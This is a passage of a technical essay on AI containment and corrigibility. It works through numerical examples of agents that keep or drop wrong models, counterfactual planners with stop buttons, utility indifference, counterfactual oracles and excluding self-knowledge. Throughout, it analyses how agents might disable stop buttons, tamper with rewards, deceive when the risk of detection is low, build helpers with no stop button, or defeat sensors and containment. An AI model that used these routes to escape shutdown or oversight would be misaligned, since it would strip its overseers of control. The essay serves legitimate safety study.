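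Even a pessimistic model class works only if the designer knows which beliefs would justify each unsafe action. In the deception model, the AI deceives only if it believes the risk of detection is below a critical value, which depends on the stakes. If successful deception were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would rise from 0.45 to 0.9, and the range from 0.9 to 1 would no longer lie wholly above it. At 10,000, the critical risk would be about 0.99. A minimum risk that prevents deception in ordinary tasks can therefore fail to prevent it when the AI has the most to gain. Real systems also have many unsafe actions, and each may depend on different beliefs. For example, an AI that is sure people would detect an outright lie may still see little risk in leaving out an important fact.

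A higher floor would help with large stakes, but it would also make the AI refuse more actions that are safe and useful. Suppose the module that estimates the risk of deception also estimates the risk of a network repair, and its estimates never fall below 0.9. The repair gains 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, so it is worth 90 on average. The AI expects −80 at best, so it leaves the network alone, which is worth 10. Because it never attempts the repair, it gets no evidence that the estimate is wrong, and even with that evidence the estimate could not fall below 0.9.

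All these calculations hold the model class fixed. Esponda and Pouzo note that agents in this theory never consider that their model might be wrong, although many real decision-makers know that their models are approximations. The low ceiling also depends on the agent never doubting its model. If the agent widened its class to include 0.8, the designer would have to repeat the elimination with the wider class, and the outside action would survive.

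## When an agent gives up its wrong model

People sometimes drop a model, as astronomers dropped Ptolemy's, and a capable AI might do the same with the one its designer chose. Ba worked out which wrong models can survive when the agent compares them with alternatives, in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021; revised version in the *American Economic Review*, 2026).

### Switching to a rival

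In Ba's theory, a *model* is a model class together with a prior over its hypotheses. The agent starts with one model and keeps a rival in reserve. It updates its beliefs within both, but acts on the one it currently holds. It also keeps track of the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the rival makes all the data so far than the current model does:

Bayes factor = (probability of the data under the rival) / (probability of the data under the current model).

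Each probability is an average over the hypotheses in that model, weighted by their priors. The agent switches when the Bayes factor exceeds a fixed threshold, and it switches back only if the factor falls below 1 divided by that threshold. Ba mentions that statisticians recommend 20 for "strong evidence". The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the two models and average them, because Ba doubts that people can do this for contradictory world views.

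A model *persists* against a rival if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually keeps it for good. Ba defines three kinds of robustness:

- A *globally robust* model persists against every rival, including the true model.
- A *locally robust* model persists against every rival whose predictions and prior are close enough to its own.
- A *constrained locally robust* model only has to persist against close rivals from a particular family. For example, an investor who assumes that all shares have the same average return might reconsider how volatile they are without questioning that assumption.

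### Which wrong models can survive

Ba proved that a model is locally robust for some prior exactly when it is globally robust for some prior, although local robustness might seem much easier to achieve. Both require a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent can reach and stay in. This means that an agent that never questioned the model would have some chance of eventually taking only the equilibrium actions.

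If a model mispredicts the agent's own data, there is always a nearby model that predicts it slightly better. Suppose the agent keeps going outside and believes that this is rewarded with probability 0.3, when the true probability is 0.8. A model that moves the prediction only 1 per cent of the way to the truth, to 0.305, gains about 0.012 nats per step over the agent's model. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats double the odds.) A threshold of 100 corresponds to 4.6 nats, so the new model typically reaches it after about 390 steps. Raising the threshold only delays the switch, because the evidence keeps growing and the threshold doesn't, so it does not enlarge the set of models that can survive.

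The monopolist gives up its wrong model. At its long-run mix of prices, each step adds an average of 0.52 nats of evidence for the true demand line, so the evidence would typically cross even a threshold of a million after about 27 steps. The designer would welcome this, because a seller who knows the true demand always charges the low price, which was the inside action.

The overconfident worker can keep its model because its equilibrium effort produces exactly the output it expects. An underconfident worker may not be able to keep its model. In Ba's example, an artist's average sales are (effort + talent) × demand. True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, but the artist is certain that talent is 0. At an effort of 1, sales average 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4 and raises effort to 2. Sales then average 6, which suggests a demand of 3, and the artist goes back to an effort of 1. No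 single level of demand fits both results, so the artist eventually gives up the model if the rival model is correct.

An agent can keep a model that predicts badly if the rivals it considers come from a constrained family. This requires a Berk–Nash equilibrium at which no nearby model in the family fits better, along with some technical conditions. An agent that can revise its beliefs only in certain directions may therefore keep a large error in another.

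### How much prior weight a model needs

If a suitable equilibrium exists, a model is globally robust for at least one prior, but this doesn't show which priors work. Ba's second theorem identifies them, provided that every action helps to tell the model's hypotheses apart and the equilibria meet a further technical condition. The hypotheses that support the equilibria must together have a prior probability of at least 1 divided by the threshold.

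Suppose a task succeeds half the time. The agent's model contains two hypotheses, success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and gives the first a prior of only 0.04. The rival model contains only 0.5. As the data rule out 0.3, the Bayes factor in the rival's favor approaches 1/0.04 = 25. An agent with a threshold of 20 abandons its model even though it contains the true rate, while an agent with a threshold of 30 keeps it. The threshold affects which priors let a model survive, but not which models can survive given a suitable prior.

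A simple wrong model can therefore be more robust than a complicated correct one. Ba illustrates this with a reader who chooses among three news outlets in a politically neutral world. Stories favourable to the left make up 60 per cent of the left-wing outlet's coverage, 50 per cent of the neutral outlet's and 40 per cent of the right-wing outlet's. The correct model allows for a left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning world. The wrong model leaves out the neutral world and underestimates the outlets' bias. It predicts a 60 per cent share in the left-wing outlet if the world leans left, and a 40 per cent share in the right-wing outlet if the world leans right, which are exactly the shares those outlets publish. A reader who believes the world leans one way will prefer the outlet that leans the same way, and its coverage will then confirm the belief.

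Both hypotheses in the wrong model support an equilibrium, so the wrong model is globally robust for any prior. With a threshold of 20, the correct model is globally robust only if it gives the neutral world a prior of at least 5 per cent. Below that, the reader may abandon the correct model for the wrong one and never return, so an AI that can revise its model won't necessarily revise it towards the truth.

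### The low ceiling when the agent can doubt it

The low ceiling limits the agent's estimate for the outside action to 0.3. Ba's second theorem doesn't apply because the inside action doesn't help the agent distinguish between its hypotheses about the outside, but the result can be calculated directly. Suppose a rival model also gives the inside action a 0.5 chance of reward but gives the outside action a 0.8 chance. Both models assign the same probability to every inside result, so the Bayes factor is still exactly 1 after a million inside steps, and the agent never switches, whatever its threshold.

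A rival model that makes different predictions about the inside action can still replace the agent's current model by chance. While the agent stays inside, the probability that such a rival's Bayes factor ever exceeds the threshold is at most 1 divided by the threshold, or 1 per cent for a threshold of 100. If this happens and the rival also assigns the outside action a value above 0.5, the agent goes outside, where the results confirm the switch.

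The risk grows with the number of rival models. Ba's *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025) gives an example in which an agent abandons the true model because it considers too many alternatives. There are K equally likely outcomes, and each of K rivals assigns a probability close to 1 to a different one. Whichever outcome occurs first, one rival gave it almost K times the probability that the true model did. The agent adopts that rival and switches to an action for which all the models make the same predictions, so it never gets evidence that would change its mind. Setting the switching threshold higher than the number of rivals restores the main theorem, but an AI that generates many rival models would need a very high threshold.

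The low ceiling is much weaker if faults or random exploration sometimes force the agent outside. Each outside step adds, on average,

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53 nats

in favour of the truth over 0.3, the best hypothesis in the class. A threshold of 100 therefore falls after about nine trials. The last column of the table assumes one forced trial in every 1,000 steps:

| Threshold | Nats needed | Outside trials | Steps before the agent switches |
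|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | about 6 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 4.6 | about 9 | 9,000 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | about 26 | 26,000 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | about 39 | 39,000 |

These numbers are typical, but an agent can give up its wrong model sooner by luck. In about one run in three, the first five trials all succeed, which already favours the truth by 135 to 1. An agent that spreads its prior evenly from 0 to 0.3 also gives up sooner, because most of its hypotheses fit the results even worse than 0.3 does.

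The agent doesn't have to guess the true number either. After nine trials with seven payoffs, a rival model that removes the ceiling and spreads its prior evenly from 0 to 1 is ahead of the evenly spread class by 189 to 1. Under the rival model, the outside action has an estimated 0.73 chance of paying off, so the agent goes outside deliberately. With a fixed class, the agent would have stayed inside for good after the same nine trials.

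Ba's agents never experiment to find out which model is right. The main theorems also cover an agent that plans ahead within its current model, but not one that anticipates switching models. Ba conjectures that fewer wrong models survive as such an agent becomes more patient, and the running example suggests the same. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to the outside action yielding a reward 0.8 of the time, and otherwise expects it to do so 0.15 of the time. Trying it once lowers the agent's expected reward on that step by about 0.34. If that trial revealed the truth, it would raise expected reward by 0.003 on every later step, so it would be worthwhile with about 115 steps left. A real trial reveals less, so it would take more remaining steps to be worthwhile, but even a slight doubt gives a patient agent the same reason to explore as a high ceiling does.

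### Other ways to test a model

These results depend partly on how the agent compares models. The Bayes factor penalises a model for spreading its prior over many hypotheses. Ba also considers an agent that compares only the best-fitting hypothesis of each model, which removes the penalty. If the rival model allows every possible probability for the inside action, it always fits at least as well as the original model. The observed share of inside payoffs eventually drifts about three standard errors from one half, which is enough to pass a threshold of 100, and the agent switches to the rival permanently. If the rival also allows every probability for the outside action, the switch removes the ceiling even if the agent has never tried that action.

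An agent can also test its model directly against the data, without comparing it to a rival model. Ba describes a theory of this kind by the economists Cho and Kasa, in which the speed at which learning approaches a self-confirming equilibrium determines which model dominates. The low-ceiling model would quickly fail such a test outside. Inside, the model is correct and fails only by chance, but a chance failure becomes more likely as tests are repeated. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of rejecting a correct model at least once in 1,000 separate batches of data.

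Selective attention has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, summarise a theory by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein in which agents notice only events that their current model makes relevant to their payoffs. Such an agent may never collect the evidence that would make it doubt the model. The theory assumes that actions don't influence outcomes, so it doesn't cover the running example, but the same idea can be applied to it. Under the low ceiling, no outside result could make the outside action look better, so the agent has no reason to record any. It could go through hundreds of forced trials and keep its model. Under the high ceiling, outside results could change its decision, so it would pay attention to them.

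A designer could hardly rely on this if the system keeps complete logs, because the agent could go back to data it once ignored.

### When some agents adopt a wider model

Fudenberg and Lanzani study whether a large population's existing behaviour survives when a small share of its agents adopts a wider class of models. Each generation learns from the actions and results of the one before, and models that lead to higher payoffs spread.

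Every self-confirming equilibrium resists such a change, because the old model already predicts the population's data perfectly and a wider one can't do better. Other equilibria can break down in two ways. The agents with the wider model may find a better action and multiply. Or they may do no better than before, but their new action may produce data that lead agents with the old model to change their own action.

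A better-fitting model doesn't always lead to a better action, though. An agent that drops one wrong assumption but keeps the others can overshoot the best action and earn less than it did with the original error, so the original error persists.

A developer who runs many copies of an AI on shared data has a population of this kind. Suppose one copy starts to consider outside payoffs of up to 0.8 and goes outside. Its results can persuade the other copies under the high ceiling, but not under the low one. Under either ceiling, that copy earns 0.8 per step while the rest earn 0.5, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring copies would also spread the wider model.

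The theorem on self-confirming equilibria doesn't rule this out. As Ba points out, it relies on agents with the wider model being *able* to go on behaving as before. Containment requires that they actually do so, and a copy that can now consider 0.8 will find no evidence against 0.8 in the inside data.

Fudenberg and Lanzani also suggest that errors last longer in a closed group of similar agents. Agents with different preferences take different actions, which produces more varied data and makes it more likely that a wider model will lead to a better choice. Identical copies of an agent doing the same task would therefore be easier to contain than a varied group.

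### Agents that hedge

An agent may suspect that its model is wrong without having another to replace it. It can then hedge by choosing actions that would still do fairly well if the model were somewhat off. A standard rule from economists' work on robust control gives each action the value

minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × KL divergence of p from the model's prediction].

The agent imagines that the results follow some distribution p that is worse than its model predicts, but counts large departures from the model as less plausible. The number λ measures its concern. When λ is near zero, the value is the ordinary expected payoff. When λ is very large, it is close to the worst payoff that the model considers possible. For an action that pays 1 with probability θ and otherwise 0, the formula becomes

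−(1/λ) × ln(1 − θ + θe^(−λ)).

With λ = 1, the agent values the inside action at 0.38 and an outside action with θ = 0.3 at 0.21. At any level of concern, the action with the higher θ has the higher value, so hedging alone doesn't undermine the low ceiling. The agent allows for the outside being worse than its model predicts, but not better.

Hedging can still lead the agent to take the outside action if that action looks safer. Suppose the agent knows that the outside action yields 0.4 for certain. An agent that doesn't hedge prefers the inside action, which it expects to yield 0.5 on average. Once λ exceeds about 0.82, the agent prefers the certain 0.4.

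In separate work, Lanzani studies an agent whose concern that its model is wrong depends on how well the model has explained the data. A lenient agent attributes most of the unexplained evidence to chance, and its actions converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as they would if it had no doubts. A demanding agent treats a failure to explain a few early results as a long-run failure. If its concern grows without limit, it ends up judging each action by the action's worst payoff.

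Between these extremes, an agent can cycle between staying inside and leaving. Let λ be 20 times the average misfit per step, and suppose the inside action yields a reward with probability 0.7, while the agent is certain that the probability is 0.5. The misfit is 0.082 nats on each inside step and zero on each outside step, because the outside action always yields the 0.4 the agent expects. If the agent stays inside, λ rises towards 1.65, and the agent leaves once λ passes 0.82. Outside, its average misfit falls until it is willing to return. In the long run it spends half its steps outside, even though the permitted work is better than its model predicts. Such an agent needs an accurate model of its permitted work, because results that are better than predicted can drive it outside just as worse ones can.

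### Forbidding doubt, or keeping the false part untested

A designer could try to prevent doubt by giving the agent no rival models and no way to test the one it has. The low ceiling then holds no matter how much the agent sees of the outside. But the agent also can't correct mistakes in its permitted work, and some of those mistakes, like the monopolist's, lead to the forbidden action. It may also be hard to build an AI that compares scientific theories for its users but can't compare theories about its own situation. And an agent that could remove this restriction might not want to keep it.

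The alternative is to let the agent doubt anything, but arrange that nothing it observes bears on the false part of its model. The designer then doesn't have to limit how the agent reasons about evidence, and the agent can correct its model of the permitted work. But the agent must never collect about nine trials' worth of evidence, whether through its own faults, from other agents or from anything it reads. A patient agent must also expect too little benefit from a deliberate test to run one. The designer has to maintain these conditions, in the agent's environment as well as its beliefs, for as long as the agent runs.

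A compromise would let the agent revise everything except the ceiling, much like Ba's constrained family of rivals. If it then sees the outside action pay 80 per cent of the time, it has to find another explanation, such as a payoff counter that is faulty outside and records 71 per cent of failures as payoffs. Together with a believed payoff probability of 0.3, this explanation predicts the observed 80 per cent, so more outside trials would never count against it. The agent would stay inside, but if its operators asked it to report on the outside, it would wrongly tell them that the counter was faulty there.

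## Designs that plan with a false model but keep true beliefs

A false belief lasts only if the agent can't doubt it or never sees evidence against it. A designer can do without either condition by leaving the agent's beliefs alone. The agent learns as accurate a model as it can. Its program then changes one thing in a copy of that model, called the *planning model*, and the agent takes whichever action is best according to the planning model.

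In the running example, the agent could learn from outside results that the outside action yields a reward with probability 0.8. Its planning model would still use 0.3, so it would stay inside. More evidence wouldn't change this, because observations update only the learned model, and the program overwrites this one number whenever it copies that model for planning.

### From the learned model to the planning model

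Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, set out a general method for building such agents. It uses two diagrams. The *learning world* contains the agent's real surroundings and its record of what has happened there. The *planning world* is a simulation that the agent uses to choose its actions. At each step:

1. The agent adds the latest state, its action and the resulting state to its record.
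2. A learning program turns the record into a prediction function, which estimates how likely each next state is after a given state and action.
3. The agent builds a planning world that starts from the present state, uses the prediction function to work out what follows, and scores the results with a reward function.
4. The agent finds the plan with the highest expected total reward in the planning world and performs its first action in reality.

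An ordinary planning agent makes its planning world as accurate as it can. In a *counterfactual planner*, the designer deliberately makes the planning world differ from reality.

The simplest change is to make the planning world end after a fixed number of steps, although the real agent goes on acting. This would make the agent short-sighted, which the high ceiling requires. For example, a planning world that always ends 20 steps ahead would keep an agent with that ceiling inside for good, because its plans would always be too short for the outside action to be worth trying.

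### A stop button that the plan ignores

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for ten steps. With probability one half, its operators will press a stop button after step five. The agent can disable the button at the start, but doing so lowers its total reward by 1.

| Model used for planning | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of disabling it | Gain from disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
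| Accurate | 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | +1.5 |
| Button has no effect | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1 |

An agent that plans with the accurate model disables the button, and would accept a loss of up to 2.5 to do so. If the agent instead plans as if the button had no effect, it won't accept any loss to disable the button, no matter how likely its operators are to press it.

In Holtman's design, the agent's program has two modes, "go" and "stop". When someone presses the button, the program switches to "stop" and from then on produces only a null action, so the agent doesn't need any desire to stop. The planning world leaves out these modes, so the agent can foresee the button press but still plans as if it will keep working afterwards.

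The program also switches to "stop" when a time limit expires, in case the overseers can no longer reach the button, or when the planning world's expected total reward rises above a fixed maximum. Holtman treats that total as a measure of the agent's power, so this maximum is meant to catch a sudden increase in what the agent can do.

Holtman argues that greater intelligence gives the agent no direct reason to remove the button, because it only improves the agent's plans for the planning world. The reward function exists only in that world, where the button does not reduce the agent's reward. In his view, expecting a sufficiently intelligent agent to remove the button to gain more reward confuses the real agent with the simulated one.

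### Correcting the reward function

Operators may want to correct an agent's goal instead of stopping it. Holtman considers a paperclip-making agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function. In one step, the agent can either make ten paperclips, for a reward of 10, or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An ordinary planner that expects the terminal to determine its future rewards will type in the new function. It would start a fight for the terminal even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning.

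The counterfactual version scores every future step with the current reward function, so the agent would gain nothing by typing in a new one and would lose ten paperclips. If the operators enter a correction, the agent starts planning with the corrected function.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that scoring the future by the present reward function isn't enough. It also matters whether the agent expects its later actions to follow that function. In their grid-world example, the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the mistake, and other squares let the agent change the settings itself. Three agents behave as follows:

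- An agent that simply maximises the reward it will observe changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both.
- An agent that uses its present reward function, but foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present reward function and ignores the effect of future corrections doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

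Holtman's terminal design is of the last kind. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function if the function doesn't directly affect the surroundings and rewards depend only on the state of the surroundings. The first assumption fails if other people can read the function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent that ignores changes to its reward function lets users correct it, while one that anticipates them is better at protecting the function from accidents.

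### Utility indifference

An older method changes the agent's reward and leaves even its planning model accurate. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that foresaw this would try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the result of a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and wiring the explosives so that one result would almost certainly set them off.

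Let u be the AI's original utility. For possible worlds that share the same history up to the event, the new utility in the worlds with the explosive result is

v = u − (average u with the explosive result) + (average u with the other result).

In all other worlds, v equals u. The two results now have the same expected value, so the AI's earlier decisions don't depend on how likely each one is. The designer needs access to u but doesn't have to understand it.

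In the stop-button example, the agent receives a compensation of 5 if its operators stop it. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 10, and disabling it is worth 9. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, as does an agent that plans as if the button had no effect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proved more generally that an agent acting as if an event were impossible behaves exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is constant whenever the event happens. For example, someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who knows the coin is fair but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because the bet then matters only if it lands tails. A designer can therefore make an agent act as if it held a false belief without giving it that belief.

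The theorem requires an event whose probability the agent can't influence. Being stopped isn't such an event, because the agent can disable the button. If being stopped always gave the agent a total reward of c, leaving the button alone would be worth 5 + 0.5c. The agent would still disable the button if c were below 8, and it would have a reason to get itself stopped if c were above 10.

Compensation avoids the need to guess c, but it can create other incentives. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. Its compensation for being stopped equals the reward it expects if nothing presses the button. With the arm in place, the button goes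 unpressed only after heads, so the compensation is 10 and the agent expects 10 however the coin lands. It therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails.

Soares and colleagues suggested that reasoning about counterfactuals might remove this problem, and Holtman's planner does avoid it. In the planning world, pressing the button has no effect and tails still yields nothing. Both options are worth 5, so the agent won't build the arm if doing so reduces utility at all. *Utility indifference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, warns that an agent using a related causal method might assign almost no probability to the actual world, because it ignores real correlations between the button and other events. Holtman's agent can keep those correlations in its learned model, and it starts each new plan from the state it currently observes.

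### An oracle that plans for unread answers

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle.

A *counterfactual oracle* earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, a random event hides the answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people see the answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing by persuading a reader, as long as it can't manipulate the automatic system. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two linked worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends only on the second.

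The oracle's answers accurately describe a world in which nobody reads them, which may differ from the real one. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody read the prediction. If people read it, the profit was 70 per cent of the fixed figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 and a published prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published answers could instead have predicted 10.5, which would have come true once published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

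Holtman's version uses a planning world in which the screen always stays blank, so operators never have to hide a real answer. The learning program must then predict how people react to a blank screen, a reaction it may never have observed. Holtman suggests that the program learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. Both versions have trouble if people who see no answer would consult a second oracle, because the first oracle would then predict a world influenced by the second one's answer.

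### What the agent gains from accurate beliefs

An agent that questions the low ceiling may abandon it after only a few outside trials. The same trials wouldn't remove a false planning model, because the program creates that model by making the same change to a copy of whichever model the agent adopts. The agent can compare as many rival models as it likes and adopt the best, so the designer doesn't have to keep evidence from it or stop it from doubting its model.

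The error also doesn't spread to other beliefs. The overconfident worker's mistake about its ability distorted its estimate of the return on effort. Suppose the worker instead learned its ability and the return correctly, and its program raised only the ability in the planning model. The worker would still choose the correct effort, because the best effort depends only on the return. If operators asked about its ability, it could answer correctly from its learned model.

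Orseau and Armstrong showed that some simple learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, don't learn to resist interruptions. Arbital objects that these algorithms can't conceive of being interrupted, while a general intelligence probably could. By contrast, a counterfactual planner can know about its stop button and predict when people will press it.

This kind of containment can also work from the first step, because the agent doesn't need to learn that the outside action is bad. But it covers only planned actions. If the agent sometimes takes random actions to gather data, one of those could be an outside action.

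### Finding the part to change

A designer must find the relevant part of the planning model before changing it. *Stop button*, a related proposal, requires a model modular enough for the designer to identify the variable that represents whether a human wants to press the button. A learned model may have no such variable, or may represent the same fact in several places.

In Holtman's design, the designer writes the overall structure of the planning world by hand, and only the prediction function is learned. The "go" and "stop" modes belong to the hand-written part, so the designer can omit them without searching the learned part. This works well for a stop button that acts on the agent's own program. It helps less with outside actions, because the learned part predicts their effects. The designer could overwrite the predicted payoff of an action labelled "outside", but an agent that operates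 a computer has no single action with that label. So, as with the dogmatic prior, the designer needs a program that recognises every forbidden action.

The learned part can also bring back a reason to disable the button. Suppose pressing it also halves the output of the agent's factory. The planning world leaves out the effect on the agent's program but correctly predicts the effect on the factory. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 8.75, while disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it.

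Holtman also considers a learned model that includes the agent's own hardware and predicts what that hardware will do, regardless of which action the plan specifies. Such a model could fit the agent's past data perfectly and still be useless for comparing plans. Holtman thinks random exploration and a preference for simpler models would usually prevent this.

A designer can add the method fairly naturally to an agent that already plans with an explicit model. But for a system that learns its actions directly from rewards, Holtman says that training on a reward for imitating a counterfactual planner would work in theory but might take impractically long.

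### Real effects of plans for an imaginary world

The agent carries out its plan in the real world, where the button does work. In the stop-button example, suppose it could spend all ten steps on a project that yields 12 at the end and nothing before. Under the planning model, the project is worth 12 and ordinary work 10, so the agent chooses the project. But its operators stop it half the time, so the project actually averages 6 and ordinary work 7.5. An agent that administers a network might remove an old firewall at step five, intending to install a new one at step six. If its operators stop it in between, the network has no protection.

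Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with their form of utility indifference has the same blind spot. Before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will.

An agent that ignores a signal from a device may still interfere with the device itself. Holtman's paperclip maker has no reason to influence what people type into the terminal, but it might dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal nearby.

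The people in the planning world can also cause problems. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, they attacked the agent because their input terminal didn't work, and this changed the real agent's behaviour in unexpected ways. The agent might also plan to threaten people into making paperclips. Such threats work better if nobody can press the stop button, so the agent would have an indirect reason to block the button first. Holtman says overseers should watch for this and press the button in time, and that the limit on power may stop the agent if its plan looks very likely to succeed, but accepts that both defences could fail.

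### An agent that doesn't look after its button

An agent with no reason to disable its stop button may also have no reason to maintain it. If the button in the example wore out unless the agent spent 0.1 on repairs, then under the planning model, repairing it would be worth 9.9 and neglecting it would be worth 10.

Soares and colleagues proved a similar result for utility indifference. Their agent won't give up any ordinary utility to keep its shutdown function working. In their example, the agent writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would make no effort to ensure that the machines obey a stop command, even if ignoring the command would be disastrous. The disaster would lower the agent's utility after a shutdown, but its compensation would rise by the same amount.

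They had no solution, and pointed out that an agent required to preserve its shutdown function at any cost might waste resources checking it repeatedly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that the timing of the compensation also matters. If the compensation only matches what the agent would expect after reaching the point where someone can press the button, the agent may still gain by avoiding that point.

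Holtman proposes protecting the agent's hardware with sensors and penalties. Suppose the designer caps rewards so that tampering can gain the agent at most B, and sets a penalty of 200B for setting off a sensor. Even a plan with a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection then has an expected penalty of 2B, twice the most it could gain. Holtman also suggests a decoy button that gives more reward than any tampering could. An agent that found a way past the sensors would press the decoy first, and its program would then switch to "stop". The agent's planning world leaves out the stop, so the agent doesn't avoid the button.

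### Successors and helpers

An agent might also build another agent to help with its task. It has no reason to give the helper a stop button, because a stop button has no value in the world it plans with. Holtman's limit on power might stop the first agent before it finished building a powerful helper, but it wouldn't automatically stop a helper that was already running. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep its indifference unless it had a special reason to drop it, but warned that this wasn't guaranteed.

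Containment can fail even with a correctly edited planning model if the agent can build a helper. Suppose the program in the running example changes only the payoff that the agent expects from going outside itself. The rest of the planning model is accurate, so it predicts that a helper would be rewarded outside with probability 0.8. If the agent could collect the helper's rewards, sending the helper outside would earn the agent 0.3 more per step than staying inside. That adds up to 30 over 100 steps, so the agent would sacrifice up to that much reward to build a helper.

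## Designs that limit what the agent can believe

An agent with an edited planning model still knows the truth and may use that knowledge in ways the designer overlooked. Other designs keep the agent from learning the relevant facts, or arrange its surroundings so that the belief that keeps it contained is true.

### Leaving a subject out

In the entry on epistemic exclusion, Yudkowsky asks how to build an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. This is hard because most facts are linked to many others. Yudkowsky expects that simple attempts would produce an AI that builds a stand-in, which isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job.

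Suppose a heater in the basement has a 1/2 chance of being on each day. When it is on, the electricity meter runs fast and the kitchen floor is warm. When it is off, neither happens. A model that leaves out the heater and treats the meter and the floor as unrelated gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. A model that adds a hidden condition affecting both, which is the heater in all but name, gives the two combinations that occur a probability of 1/2 each. The evidence favours the second model by a factor of 2 per day, or about 1,000 to 1 after ten days.

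An agent can also fill a gap by reasoning. Yudkowsky's other example is an AI mathematician that never learns whether 333 is a prime number. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 shows that 9 divides 333, and avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, which gives 333. To hide this one fact, the designer would have to disable methods that the AI needs for other arithmetic.

Yudkowsky also wanted the exclusion to be reflectively stable, meaning the AI wouldn't choose to remove it if it could rewrite itself. The exclusion's stability depends on whether the AI can tell that something is missing. An agent under the low ceiling expects to gain nothing by widening its model class, but one that sees a staircase leading down and keeps mispredicting the kitchen floor has reason to think a better model exists. In 2015 Yudkowsky knew of no research on how to build a stable exclusion.

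Yudkowsky conceded that partial exclusion may be enough for most practical purposes. One purpose is to keep an AI from modelling people in detail, since a detailed enough model might be a mind that can suffer, or might help the AI manipulate its programmers. A coarse model of people could avoid both dangers. Partial exclusion is less useful for containment, because an agent doesn't need detailed knowledge of the outside to leave. In the running example, it only needs to believe that the outside action is rewarded more than half the time.

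### An oracle with no model of itself

Steven Byrnes proposed excluding a different subject, the AI itself, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 forum post. The proposal addresses the danger, also described in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, that an oracle rewarded for accuracy may give answers that come true because people read them. Byrnes's oracle couldn't plan this because nothing in its world model would be marked as "me". It could read news about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it was that project.

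Operators would ask the oracle for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and then try the treatment themselves. If the cure worked, the news would be full of stories about the oracle. It might then answer the next question with a scenario in which scientists in Mexico learn of a treatment from their own oracle, so the treatment it described would depend on how it predicts such an oracle would behave. Byrnes suggested asking only for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles.

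One commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build one. An AI that affects the world can predict it better if it knows about its own effects, so training for accuracy favours a model of itself, just as it favours a stand-in for the basement. Byrnes withdrew two claims about which systems would lack a self-model, but still thought the problem might be tractable. To exploit its influence, the oracle would need to know what it is computing and how those computations affect the world. Byrnes wanted to prevent it from knowing what it is computing by keeping records of its processing separate from its world model, much as secure software isolates sensitive data.

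The alternative is to remove every trace of the oracle from its data. Another commenter doubted that this would work. They had worked for a company that anonymised its customer data to the legal standard and later found that it could still narrow a record down to about three people on average.

Byrnes knew of no way to extend the idea to an agent, which would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model. Byrnes replaced the proposal in a follow-up post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, but according to a note added later, is no longer excited about that direction either.

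### A premise that evidence can't easily test

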